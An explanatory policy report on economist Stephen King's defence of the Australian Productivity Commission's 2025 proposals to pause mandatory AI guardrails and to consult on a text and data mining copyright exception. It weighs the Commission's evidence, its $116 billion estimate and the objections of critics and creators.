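# Stephen King's defence of pausing Australia's AI guardrails and consulting on a copyright exception

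## What did the Productivity Commission propose in August 2025?

On 5 August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy, published a draft report on data and digital technology. Its draft recommendations included pausing a government plan for ten binding duties on organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. The report also sought public comment on the option of a copyright exception that would let people copy works for machine analysis, which may include AI training, without the owner's permission. Stephen King, an Australian economist and one of the two commissioners on the inquiry, publicly defended both the pause and the consultation.

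### The inquiry and its commissioners

The Commission can only recommend policy. The inquiry began on 13 December 2024, when the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked for five inquiries, one for each "pillar" of the government's productivity agenda. This one covered data and digital technology, and the others covered a more dynamic economy, a skilled workforce, more efficient care, and cheaper and cleaner energy. Treasury's announcement, *New PC inquiries on the five pillars of productivity* (2024), noted that average labour productivity growth in the decade to 2020 had fallen to its lowest level in 60 years. Chalmers wanted preliminary recommendations by the middle of 2025 and final reports within twelve months.

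The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) is the inquiry's interim report, which was open for comment until 15 September 2025. The first of its four reform chapters covers AI, and the others cover data access, privacy law and digital financial reporting. Chalmers's terms of reference do not mention AI by name, and the Commission chose the subject itself. It focused on regulation rather than skills, infrastructure or the government's own use of AI, partly because businesses had asked for more certainty about the rules.

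King's background is in competition economics. According to his official biography, the Productivity Commission's *Stephen King*, he has a doctorate from Harvard and has held professorships at Melbourne and Monash universities. He also sat on the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national competition regulator, and chaired its mergers committee. He served there from 2004 to 2009, according to Monash Lens' *Stephen King*. He joined the Productivity Commission full-time in July 2016 and has been a part-time commissioner since January 2022. In the interim report, he disclosed two outside interests: a part-time post at Monash and his leadership of a statutory review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022.

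The second commissioner was Julie Abramson. The interim report gives both the title "Commissioner" and ranks neither above the other, though the press singled out King from the first day. Cropp (2024), in *Privacy skeptic to lead Australian data productivity inquiry*, reported for the legal news service MLex that King would lead the study, and described him as a longstanding sceptic of data privacy laws and AI regulation.

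### The guardrails

The Commission wanted to pause a plan developed by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In January 2024, after a first round of consultation, the government had reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm from AI. On 5 September 2024 the department published its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), a list of ten practices, or "guardrails", that any organisation could adopt. The same day, it opened consultation on a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), about making a nearly identical list compulsory for high-risk AI. The department had prepared the paper with help from an outside expert group, and Ed Husic, then the industry minister, released it, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024).

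Under the proposal, an organisation developing or deploying high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear roles, staff training and a plan for complying with the law;
2. run a risk management process, from identifying risks to mitigating them;
3. secure the system and control the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards;
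5. keep a human able to oversee the system and step in;
6. tell people when AI makes or informs decisions about them, when they are dealing with an AI, and when AI has generated content;
7. give people whom the system harms a way to complain or contest a decision;
8. share information about data, models and risks with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let third parties check compliance;
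10. carry out a conformity assessment, which certifies compliance, before the system goes on the market and periodically after that.

The voluntary list differs at the tenth place, where it has consultation with stakeholders instead of certification.

Most of these duties concern process, and what they would require depends on the system. A developer of facial recognition software would have to test its accuracy across different social groups. A developer of general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task, would have to test it for dangerous capabilities. The department left open whether the developer, a third party or a regulator would carry out the conformity assessments. The third duty also affects copyright, since it would oblige organisations to obtain their data legally and disclose its sources. Pausing the guardrails would therefore delay a disclosure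 rule of interest to authors and musicians, although the department left copyright policy to the Attorney-General's Department.

For AI uses that a developer or deployer can foresee, the department proposed using principles instead of a fixed list to decide which are high-risk. An organisation would weigh the risks to human rights, physical and mental health and safety, a person's legal position, cultural and other groups, and the economy, society, environment and rule of law. It would then consider how severe and widespread the harm might be. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not.

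The department thought general-purpose AI needed separate treatment because nobody can list in advance everything such a model might do. The Commission summarised the plan as classing these models as high-risk by default once they passed some threshold of capability, and observed that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok might all pass it. In its own text, however, the department proposed in one passage to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, then asked in its consultation questions whether they should apply to all and what might mark a model out as high-risk. Its suggestions included a measure of computing power (10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOPS) and the advice of a scientific panel. The threshold was therefore still undecided in 2024, and the default treatment was, if anything, broader than the Commission's summary implies.

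The department also offered three legal routes. Parliament could write the guardrails into existing laws sector by sector, pass framework legislation that sets common definitions and leaves enforcement to existing regulators, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. Consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, counted 275 published submissions by the middle of that month. Ten months later, Rountree, Lu and colleagues (2025) noted in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint*, a briefing for the law firm Allens, that the government had still not indicated which route it would take. The plan the Commission proposed to pause was therefore still at the consultation stage, with no duty yet in force.

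### Draft recommendations 1.1 to 1.3

The Commission's alternative starts with Australia's existing law. In draft recommendation 1.1, it asks the government to "continue, complete, publish and act on" its reviews of the gaps that AI exposes in existing regulation, and to immediately begin any it has not started. Each gap analysis would examine how people use AI in a field and how much risk a specific use adds to the status quo. The next step would be to determine whether existing rules cover that risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement, and if not, how to change them. The Commission suggested that the regulator with expertise in each field could do this work with policymakers.

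Some of this work had already been done. The health department had finished a review and thought minor legislative amendments might be needed. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had just published a review that judged its device rules robust but in need of incremental changes, for instance to definitions. The Commission presented that review as a template. On consumer law and copyright, however, the government had either not completed its reviews or not released the results. The Commission also knew of other reviews that agencies were conducting internally and had not announced.

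Draft recommendation 1.2 makes AI-specific regulation "a last resort", to be used only if existing regulatory frameworks cannot be adapted sufficiently and technology-neutral regulation is not feasible. A technology-neutral rule targets a harm whatever tool causes it. The Commission's example was the 2024 criminal law on sexual deepfakes, which bans sharing sexual images without consent, whether they are real or fake.

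Draft recommendation 1.3 applies this test to the guardrails, which the government should impose only where they address harms that existing frameworks cannot mitigate and where new technology-neutral regulation is not possible. Until the gap analyses are complete, "steps to mandate the guardrails should be paused". The Commission's main worry was that firms would have to satisfy two sets of rules for the same outcome, and that this would reduce the more than $116 billion it expected AI to add to the economy over a decade.

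The recommendation would pause the guardrails rather than abandon them, and would leave in place the voluntary standard, which the Commission praised as useful, especially to smaller businesses. But it sets no end date for the pause, and the interim report is not quite consistent about what would end it. The recommendation refers to the completion of the reviews, while the heading above that part of the chapter refers to a pause until the gap analyses are "complete and implemented". That could take much longer, since implementation may mean amending several Acts.

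Rountree and colleagues saw the Commission's approach as aligned with one of the models in the department's own paper, presumably the sector-by-sector one. The methods are similar, since both would have agencies review their own laws, but the starting assumptions differ. The department would have agencies look for missing guardrails and add them, whereas the Commission wanted them to establish first whether AI had created a risk that the law did not already deal with.

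### The copyright question

The Commission presented copyright as a case study of the same approach. In its view, the government can resolve the problems that AI raises for copyright by adapting copyright law, without a separate law on AI.

Copyright gives the owner of a text, song, film, image or piece of code control over copying it, but not over the ideas or information it contains. Training a model requires large datasets, which usually include protected works, and a computer has to copy a work at least temporarily to process it. A developer training a model in Australia therefore generally needs the owner's permission, even if the finished model never reproduces any of the work. (Whether a model's output infringes copyright is a separate issue, which the interim report does not address.) Australian law applies only to copying in Australia, and the large models are trained overseas, under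 the law of whichever country the developer works in.

Australia allows some copying without permission under exceptions known as fair dealing. The use must serve one of the purposes listed in the Copyright Act, such as research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, or news reporting, and it must be fair in the circumstances. For research or study, the Act lists factors to consider in judging fairness, including how much of the work the user copied, whether the work was available within a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price, and the effect on its market. The United States has a more open doctrine, fair use, under which any kind of use can qualify if it is fair. The Australian Law Reform Commission and the Productivity Commission had both recommended fair use, but the government had indicated that it was not inclined to adopt it.

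None of Australia's listed purposes specifically covers AI training, although a model built for research might come under research or study. A text and data mining (TDM) exception would add a purpose to the list. It would apply to any technique that finds patterns in machine-read material, so both AI developers and medical researchers running statistics over thousands of journal articles could rely on it. Because the exception would be a form of fair dealing, a developer would still have to meet the second test by showing that the copying was fair. Wolters Kluwer's *Australia’s Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining* contrasts this with the specific TDM exceptions in the European Union and Britain, which have defined limits.

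The Commission listed three options:

- no change, which would leave owners to enforce their rights under the existing law, including in court;
- measures to make licensing easier, for instance through collecting societies, which license works and collect payment on behalf of many owners at once;
- an amendment to the Copyright Act adding a fair dealing exception for TDM.

It left enforcement out of the inquiry, because the Attorney-General's Department was already working on that.

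In information request 1.1, the Commission asked the public whether the copyright regime, including licensing, needs reform, and if so, what reform and why. It asked how a TDM exception would affect the development and use of AI in Australia, what costs, benefits and risks it would bring, and whether it should be broad or limited to non-commercial uses. It also asked whether legislation or regulatory guidance should spell out which uses are fair.

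The Commission made no draft recommendation on copyright alongside these questions. The Copyright Agency, a collecting society whose members had a stake in the issue, confirmed this in its *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025), which said the Commission had only asked for feedback. Some readers understandably came away with another impression, because three of the four questions concern the exception, licensing is mentioned in brackets, and the information request refers to "the proposal to amend the Copyright Act". In their summary for clients, Rountree and colleagues listed consideration of the exception as a recommendation, next to the pause. They also described the exception as extending to commercial use, which the Commission had left as a question.

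## How did King defend the pause, and how strong was the case?

King had argued against AI-specific law for almost two years before the interim report came out, and the pause applied that position to the guardrails. He and the Commission made a good case for checking existing laws before adding new ones. Their case that the guardrails would do economic damage was much weaker, because the Commission never estimated what the guardrails would cost.

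### King's position since 2023

In December 2023 King spoke at an AI summit held by CEDA, an Australian economic think tank. Gearin (2023) reported in *Don’t overregulate AI, warns productivity chief* that King wanted lawmakers to start from a particular use of AI and work through the same steps that the draft recommendations later set out, making rules about AI itself only as a last resort. One reason was that such rules are hard to undo once whole industries have grown up around them. He also thought anyone worried about an AI risk should ask "compared to what?", since people make mistakes too.

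King developed the argument in *The right approach to AI regulation* (2024), where he called demands for AI-specific rules "largely misguided". One model can serve both risky and harmless uses, so he expected attempts to regulate the model itself to be ineffective at best. Existing regulators would instead handle most problems by issuing guidance and running test cases where the law is unclear. King also called Australia a "market minnow" that developers might skip if it wrote unusual rules of its own. He therefore argued that Australia should be a "regulation taker" and begin with overseas rules where AI-specific ones proved necessary.

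He repeated this in *The Conversation* in September 2024, eleven days after the industry department opened its consultation on the guardrails. In *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate AI* (2024), King described the guardrails as a sort of checklist for developers and saw an advantage in being "a late or last mover".

Little in King's defence was new by August 2025. He told The Guardian, for *Should big tech be allowed to mine Australians’ text and data* (2025), that the Commission's approach was "not light-touch at all". He said AI would make harmful conduct easier, cheaper and faster, but most of that conduct was already illegal, so he wanted regulators to have the resources and powers to stop "bad actors". The next day, in *Episode 7* (2025) of the Commission's podcast, King and Abramson discussed the report, which the Commission advertised as recommending a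 "growth-focused approach" to AI regulation. In *Regulating AI the right way*, an article for *The Australian*, King and Abramson (2025) wrote that governments should strengthen existing rules wherever AI exposes a gap. They would consider new AI laws only if "certain" that existing laws, suitably reformed, could no longer protect people, which is a demanding standard for a technology that changes quickly.

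King was also sceptical of public funding for the industry. He called government "a terrible entrepreneur" in Riley's *Dr Stephen King*, a *Commercial Disco* podcast episode about government support for Australian language models.

King's remark about bad actors addresses only deliberate harm, such as fraud and deepfakes. Many of the guardrails, such as testing, human oversight and record-keeping, were meant to prevent unintended harm, such as bias in hiring software. King and Abramson pointed out that negligence and discrimination law can apply in such cases, but it usually does so after someone has been harmed.

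### Existing law and double compliance

In the interim report, the Productivity Commission started from the claim that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People faked images and manipulated public opinion before AI, which lets them do both more cheaply and on a larger scale. Regulation should therefore deal with the added risk. The Commission divided high-risk uses into three classes:

- uses that existing law can control, perhaps after amendment, such as those that raise privacy issues;
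- uses that a new technology-neutral rule can control, such as sexual deepfakes;
- uses that need a technology-specific rule, which the gap analyses would identify.

The Commission worried about duplication because the guardrails would apply equally to every class, including the first two, where other law would be enough.

This is true only because the Commission defined the classes by their remedies. The number of high-risk uses in each class is a factual question, and the gap analyses that might settle it were mostly unfinished. The classification is a reason to do those analyses first, but it does not justify the Commission's heading, "Mandating the guardrails is not necessary".

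The worked example was medical devices. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) had compared its existing rules with the ten proposed guardrails and found close parallels to every one. A company that legally sells an AI-based device in Australia therefore probably already meets the guardrails' aims. If the guardrails became binding, the company would have to demonstrate compliance twice, which would add costs without changing outcomes.

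This is the best evidence in the Commission's case, but medical devices are a favourable example because they need approval before sale, unlike most products that use AI. An employer who screens CVs with software must obey discrimination law, but that law imposes no general duty to test the software beforehand or keep records for outside checks.

The amount of duplication would also depend on how Parliament wrote the law. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), writing for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, favoured framework legislation, one of the department's three options. This would set default definitions and duties from which other laws could depart, so a device company might have to satisfy only the TGA.

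In its final report, the Productivity Commission also objected that the guardrails regulate processes, such as testing and risk management, and so do not directly prevent harm. This objection is hard to reconcile with the medical example. If the TGA's rules closely parallel all ten guardrails, they must also contain many process duties, yet the Commission was content to rely on them. The Commission also accepted that Australia regulates the design of cars directly, because the government judged that technology-neutral rules were not enough to deal with defects, but it did not explain what makes AI models different.

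### Uncertainty and overseas rules

The department had promised that the guardrails would give business more certainty. The Commission expected the opposite, since courts might have to interpret the new duties and firms would have to work out how these overlapped with older ones. It thought the government should instead state a strong preference for technology-neutral rules within existing frameworks. Firms could then treat a costly economy-wide AI law as unlikely, while the government kept the option open.

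The evidence came largely from companies and industry bodies. The technology industry group AIIA reported a "wait-and-see" effect that was dampening investment. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know the timetable for the guardrails, the definition of high-risk settings and who in the supply chain would be legally responsible. Montu, a healthcare company, reported hesitancy about adopting AI but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". Much of this is frustration at not knowing what the government will do, and a pause with no end date could prolong that uncertainty.

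The Commission admitted that it was hard to know how much such worries had reduced investment, because evidence comparing Australia with other countries was limited. In its final report, it concluded that Australian businesses were adopting AI more slowly than their peers abroad, but it was uncertain how much of the difference was due to policy and suggested that Australia's generally low business investment might be part of the reason.

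The Commission based its figures on the cost of regulation on research into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. This research found that technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States, and that the entry of new apps into the global market halved. The Commission acknowledged in its final report that most of this evidence is short-term. The comparison is also loose, because the GDPR covers personal data throughout the economy, while the guardrails were for high-risk AI. Davis and colleagues objected that the Commission had counted the costs of privacy protection but not the harm it prevents.

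Between 2024 and 2025, King kept the "regulation taker" principle of following other jurisdictions but changed which ones he had in mind. In his 2024 article, he wrote that the European Union was leading the way and that developers would have to meet its rules anyway to sell there. A year later, King and Abramson warned that economy-wide AI rules could put Australia "out of step with the rest of the world".

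Other countries offered no clear lead, as the Commission itself concluded after surveying the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Members with no AI-specific law accounted for 49% of the group's GDP, and those with broad AI laws for 35%. The rest had narrow laws. Most members had passed broad laws, though, since these covered South Korea and the 22 members that belong to the European Union, or 23 of the 38.

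Davis and colleagues also doubted that Australians would benefit from protections written elsewhere. Meta had confirmed to the Australian Parliament that its European users could opt out of having their personal data used to train AI. Australian users had no such option because Australian law did not require Meta to offer one.

### The $116 billion

King cited the $116 billion estimate to the *Guardian* and in *The Australian*, and put it at about $4,300 a person. The Commission derived it by revising a much lower estimate by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist. Both calculations multiply the share of economic activity that AI affects by that activity's gain in multifactor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined.

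| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The Commission's 70% is the average of two assumptions, that AI would be cost-effective for 50% of tasks where firms build their own tools and for 90% where they buy ready-made ones. To estimate the productivity gain, the Commission started from the same saving as Acemoglu, 21.5% on each affected task. Acemoglu assumed that AI saves only labour, so he multiplied the saving by labour's share of income, which is a little over half. The Commission assumed that half of all uses would save capital as well. For example, if eight programmers can do the work of ten, they need fewer laptops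 and less office space. The Commission applied the full 21.5% to those uses and 11.4% to the others, which gives an average of about 16.4%.

The Commission converted multifactor productivity into labour productivity by dividing 2.3% by labour's share of income, 0.53, which gave about 4.3%. Australia's GDP was $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3% of that is about $116 billion. This is therefore how much higher annual output would be after ten years, not the total gain over the decade. The $4,300 is the increase in GDP per person, although The Guardian reported that King presented it as a rise in the average Australian's real wage.

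Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the assumed share of cases where AI is profitable. Raising that share from 23% to 70% alone triples the result. The Commission still had grounds for calling its estimate conservative, because most of the studies it reviewed gave higher figures, up to 13%, and much of the evidence on individual tasks came from early AI models. It acknowledged considerable uncertainty, and its final report added a low case in which a 0.5% gain would still be worth about $26 billion.

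These sums estimate AI's total benefit, not the effect of the guardrails. The Commission acknowledged in an appendix that it could not directly estimate the effects of AI reforms. To do so, it would have needed to know how much AI use the guardrails would prevent or delay. Under its model, rules that reduced AI use by a tenth would cost about $12 billion of the $116 billion, and rules that reduced it by a hundredth would cost about $1 billion, before counting any harm they prevented. The Commission gave no evidence for choosing between such figures.

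### Objections and replies

In its final report, the Commission listed ten participants, generally business and industry groups, that favoured delaying mandatory rules until the gap analyses were complete. Another 14 disagreed, including child-safety organisations, digital rights groups and unions. Three more, including the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, supported the gap analyses but had reservations about pausing the guardrails or other AI-specific laws. The Commission replied that AI-specific law might eventually be necessary, but that doing the analyses first would avoid the cost of unnecessary rules.

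The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, raised a more basic objection. Its *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) argues that "AI" in the draft recommendations could be replaced with a new form of transport without changing anything else. The institute saw this as a problem because the most advanced AI systems improve at an unpredictable pace, can do many kinds of task, and are poorly understood even by the people who build them. A use-by-use review may miss uses that appear after it ends, and regulators may not be able to judge the risks of a system whose developers cannot explain it.

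The Commission partly accepted this view. It recommended regular reviews of existing laws and expected the government's new AI Safety Institute to help regulators monitor emerging risks. But it still maintained that the harms it had examined were existing ones that AI made worse, and it did not explain how use-by-use reviews would cover a general-purpose model whose abilities change after release. The Gradient Institute had the better argument on this point, but its argument did not support adopting the guardrails immediately. The institute thought broad mandatory rules were not necessarily the most urgent step, and asked for a national body to research and measure advanced AI.

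Davis and colleagues focused on a gap in the Commission's economic case, which put a figure on AI's benefits but not on its harms. They suggested that AI might add around $500 million a year to Australians' losses from scams. This estimate is rough because it attributes a rise of more than 25% in losses in early 2025 to AI. Their other main example was Robodebt, an automated government scheme for recovering welfare debts. The government expected it to save $1.7 billion, but it led to $2.4 billion in payouts to the people affected. They acknowledged that Robodebt used a crude algorithm rather than AI. It shows how costly careless automation can be, but it also supports King's argument, because a technology-neutral rule on automated decisions would cover such a scheme and an AI-specific one might not.

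Edward Santow, a co-author and former human rights commissioner, had made a related complaint in *The Australian* just after the interim report came out, in an article republished by UTS. He wrote that the Commission's approach would demand much stronger proof from people already suffering harm than from companies predicting benefits. That imbalance remained in the final report, whose AI chapter repeats the $116 billion estimate but gives no comparable figure for harm.

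The Human Technology Institute also disputed the need to wait. Davis and colleagues considered a review of all Australian law an unnecessary "Herculean task". They proposed a quick review of the areas of greatest risk, alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission answered that the guardrails proposed in 2024 would have gone ahead without the analyses, so nobody could have known how they would fit with other laws. That is a fair criticism of the 2024 plan, but it is less convincing against the institute's proposal, in which the review's results would have shaped the guardrails as both progressed.

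Some critics thought existing laws would not work without the guardrails. The ADM+S Centre argued that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply. The Commission conceded that AI can make it harder to establish who caused a harm and who should be held responsible. It thought the remedy should vary from law to law, and that the guardrails would be unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others.

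Digital rights groups criticised the Commission more bluntly. Electronic Frontiers Australia, in *EFA slams Trump style AI deregulation* (2025), likened its advice to President Trump's AI policy. Digital Rights Watch, in *Productivity Commission promotes big tech’s regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025), accused it of having "swallowed the AI marketing hype". Within days, King and Abramson wrote that, "far from relaxing" regulation, they wanted to strengthen it where necessary. That answers the charge of deregulation as far as AI is concerned, since the Commission did not propose to repeal any AI rule and the guardrails were not yet law, but it does not address the question Digital Rights Watch (2025) raised in its submission about who would benefit from AI and at whose expense.

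The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, a union, doubted in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) that higher productivity still leads automatically to higher wages. The Commission had accepted that AI could displace a sizeable number of workers, and pointed to unemployment assistance and possible support for retraining. It responded to concerns about employers introducing AI without consulting staff by saying that workplace law already requires consultation clauses covering major changes. The Commission recorded that the Australian Council of Trade Unions and the United Workers Union considered those provisions inadequate for AI and that employer groups disagreed, but it did not settle the dispute.

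King's critics still shared much of his position. Santow thought the Commission was right to prefer technology-neutral laws, and Davis and colleagues wanted the government to try these before AI-specific ones. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces privacy law, supported a gap analysis to determine whether AI needed additional rules. Both King and the Human Technology Institute wanted better-resourced regulators. King and his critics disagreed mostly about timing and who should bear the risk during the reviews.

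### Final recommendation 1.2

By December 2025 the government had used its National AI Plan to move away from the guardrails. The Commission's final report has no separate recommendation to pause them and instead covers them in recommendation 1.2. That recommendation keeps the draft's last-resort test but also allows AI-specific regulation where technology-neutral rules "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". Under the draft, a technology-neutral rule that was feasible but ineffective could still have prevented an AI-specific one.

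The Commission also said the last-resort test applies to economy-wide regulation, and gave the EU AI Act and Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails as examples. Unlike the draft pause, the test would not lapse once the reviews were complete.

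## How did King defend the copyright consultation, and why did creators object?

King had argued for years against AI-specific rules, but on copyright he said he had no settled view. In August, King and Abramson told readers of *The Australian* that they had made no recommendation and were still collecting submissions. They therefore had to defend even asking about a text and data mining (TDM) exception, which would let AI developers copy creators' work without permission. Creators' organisations attacked the idea from the first day, and by December the Commission had decided it was too soon for an exception.

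### Small models and overseas training

King and Abramson argued that Australia has little influence over large models, which developers train overseas, and can only set the rules for training at home. Many people had told the two commissioners that copyright had "effectively taken Australia off the map" as a place to train AI, including small, task-specific models that a research institution or a medical research firm might want.

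King's case depended heavily on these small models, because the Productivity Commission had conceded in the interim report that an exception might do little for large ones. Australians could already use the large models and would probably keep using them whether or not the law changed. It was also unclear whether an exception would bring their training to Australia. An exception might help small models, but that benefit might justify only an exception for research.

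The Commission also raised an argument of principle by quoting the Australian Law Reform Commission, which in 2013 had described a growing view that text and data mining is a "non-expressive" use. On this view, copyright does not protect the information and patterns that a machine takes from a work. The argument is harder to apply to generative AI than to statistics on journal articles, because a model that has learned from novels can write fiction that competes with them. Alice Grundy, managing editor of Australia Institute Press, raised this worry in an ABC article by Heath (2025), *Australian Authors Challenge Productivity Commission's Proposed Copyright Law Exemption for AI*.

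The Commission wrote in its interim report that an exception would not be a "blank cheque", because the use "must" also be fair. King and Abramson repeated this assurance, but wrote only that the use "may" need to be fair. Under a fairness test, developers would not know what they could copy until courts had decided some cases. The Commission accepted this in its final report and suggested that legislative criteria or guidance might help.

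In his interview with The Guardian, King suggested that AI companies would also need to have obtained legal copies and paid for them, a condition the interim report did not include. That condition would have ruled out training on pirated collections such as LibGen, a database of books and academic papers that Meta used. But if he meant only that companies should pay the price of a copy, an author might earn no more than the royalty on a single sale. King also raised the option of AI companies dealing with creators through collecting societies, as businesses that play music already do.

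Heath also reported King's remark on ABC radio that "not everyone will be a winner". King seems to have been talking about AI's effect on jobs, not copyright, since he went on to say that some people would lose their jobs because of AI and would "need to be looked after". In the article, the remark reads like a dismissal of authors because it follows a passage about pirated books.

### The claim of billions in investment

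Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, claimed much greater benefits from an exception than King did. The week before the interim report came out, he called for an "urgent" overhaul of copyright law and said an exception "could unlock billions of dollars of foreign investment into Australia".

The Productivity Commission's final report found little evidence that a copyright exception would attract AI investment, and said nobody had modelled how a change in copyright law would affect investment in Australian AI training. For Britain, Europe Economics had estimated that a commercial exception would raise investment in activities related to text and data mining by £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion, compared with keeping the existing non-commercial exception. The Commission considered this very modest for an economy of Britain's size.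 Developers also consider the cost of electricity and the supply of skilled workers, so an exception might not be enough to attract them. Grundy weighed the $116 billion estimate against the harm to artists, but that figure is for AI as a whole and does not measure the benefit of an exception.

Farquhar returned to the subject in 2026. The independent MP Sophie Scamps said in *Adjournment Debate on AI and the Future of the Arts* that he had told a summit in Sydney it was impossible to train a model in Australia while doing deals with rights holders. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) called this nonsense.

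Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, gave a better reason to reconsider the law. She told ABC radio that a developer trying to act legitimately might be unable to identify every copyright owner and get a licence from each, and that it was unclear whether the law allowed training even purely for research. "Everyone loses", she said. She wanted a compromise that would permit responsible local development while recognising creators' interests. CSIRO, the national science agency, partly supported her argument in its submission, saying it could not rely confidently on the existing exception for research or study because it was unclear how courts would judge fairness.

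### Income and consent

ARIA (2025) rejected the exception as "ill-considered" on the day the interim report appeared. The Australian Society of Authors (2025), which has about 4,200 members, opposed it just as strongly. In a statement carried by IT Brief Australia, its chief executive, Lucy Hayward, said an exception would give technology companies "a free pass" to profit from authors' work while creators got nothing. The "blank cheque" assurance had not convinced the society.

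Authors earn little from writing. Heath put their average income at $18,200 a year, and ANU Policy Brief's *The Productivity Commission is floating AI copyright exemptions* put writers' average earnings from their writing at about $18,500. Neither figure measures how much they would lose under an exception. *Australian Authors’ Sentiment on Generative AI*, a survey by Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025), found that fewer than 1% of respondents had been paid for AI training through a publishing agreement, and about 1% had been paid for it elsewhere. An exception would therefore mainly threaten income that authors hope to earn later.

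Liang and colleagues, at Macquarie University, surveyed the society's members online in November and December 2024 and received 419 responses. They found that 79% would not allow AI training on their existing works, whether or not they were paid, and that 91% thought unpaid training was unfair. Among those who would agree if paid, half wanted at least $1,000 per work. The respondents were volunteers and made up about a tenth of the society's current membership, so the survey may not represent authors as a whole. Hayward wanted a licensing system that paid authors, but payment would not resolve the objections of many of these respondents.

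### Approval after the fact

Writers' and music organisations also feared that an exception would approve copying that had already happened. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, made this charge in *Music industry bodies warn PC proposal would "legitimise digital piracy"* (2025). ASIG, a screen industry group, argued in a joint submission that Australia had to resolve the use of "stolen intellectual property" before anyone could assess AI's effect on productivity. Claire Pullen, chief executive of the Australian Writers' Guild, said in the guild's *Writers push back against any changes to copyright law for Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission should be recommending that technology companies follow Australian law.

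This goes too far as a legal argument. The Commission had not proposed a retrospective exception, and an Australian exception would not excuse copying in the United States, whose courts must decide whether it was lawful. But the Commission gave grounds for the suspicion by listing the fact that developers were already training on unlicensed works among the considerations for its consultation, without explaining how this should affect views on an exception.

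APRA AMCOS also asked why the Commission would pursue an exception that was unlikely to affect which models Australians could use. King's answer was the small local models, which the APRA AMCOS statement did not mention. APRA AMCOS also pointed to an inconsistency in the Commission's treatment of Indigenous culture. In 2022 the Commission had called for new cultural rights legislation and firm action against fake Indigenous art, but Leah Flanagan, who heads APRA AMCOS's Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander music office, said the Commission now seemed content to allow the "digital theft" of the same heritage in songs and music.

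### Licensing as an alternative

The Copyright Agency's *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) argued that Australia did not need an exception to develop AI or host data centres, and that an exception would harm the creative industries and AI products that rely on new, high-quality content. The agency's annual licence already allowed staff at client businesses to use news articles in prompts, and it was discussing licences for datasets. This did not yet prove that training licences would work, because using an article in a prompt is different from training a model on it.

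Deals between AI developers and large rights holders were stronger evidence. The Commission's final report lists agreements covering news, books, academic journals, images and music. ElevenLabs, which makes an AI music generator, agreed with two music companies to stop users from putting artists' names or song titles in prompts. ARIA warned in September that an exception would undermine existing deals. The Law Council of Australia, which has no comparable stake in royalties, also thought the copyright regime was unlikely to need major reform.

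### The Senate hearing

On 30 September 2025 King and Abramson appeared before a Senate inquiry into national cultural policy. The committee's chair, Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, and Liberal senator Sarah Henderson both attacked the Commission. In *'It doesn't understand what a lounge room in Shepperton smells like'*, Brennan (2025) called this a rare show of unity.

The Commission admitted that it had not consulted the creative industries before publishing the interim report, according to The Guardian's *Briggs warns Australia will struggle to ‘get the genie back’* (2025). Hanson-Young pointed out that it had consulted Mastercard, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and asked who had told it that copyright was a problem. Startup Daily's *AI is ‘taking money away’ from content creators, Senate committee told* (2025) reported that the Commission had not consulted collecting societies.

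Despite this admission, the Commission already knew the views of several creative-sector organisations. Its interim report had cited written responses from APRA AMCOS, ARIA, the Australian Society of Authors and others, and had quoted the Copyright Agency and Creative Australia, the government's arts funding body. The Commission had met technology companies but presumably not these organisations. King told the senators that it had been "consulting widely, particularly since our interim report".

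The Commission also admitted that it had not modelled how an exception would affect the creative economy. Pullen told the committee that her guild had done more modelling than the Commission. The Australian Writers' Guild's *Australian writers blast Productivity Commission's lack of modelling in AI Report* (2025) gives an estimate that creative workers could lose more than $1.7 billion in wages and 2,000 jobs to AI by 2035. APRA AMCOS forecast $519 million in cumulative losses for music creators by 2028, according to The Music's *APRA AMCOS On Tech Companies & AI*. Both estimates cover the effects of AI in general, not the effects of an exception.

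Henderson accused the Commission of "waving the white flag" on Australian artists. King replied that it was "not realistic" to stop developers not subject to Australian law from using Australian content. He said copyright law was not fit for purpose, because creators were generally not benefiting from training overseas and Australia was missing out on AI development. An exception might help AI development in Australia, but it would not make overseas developers pay, and it would remove creators' right to charge for some training in Australia.

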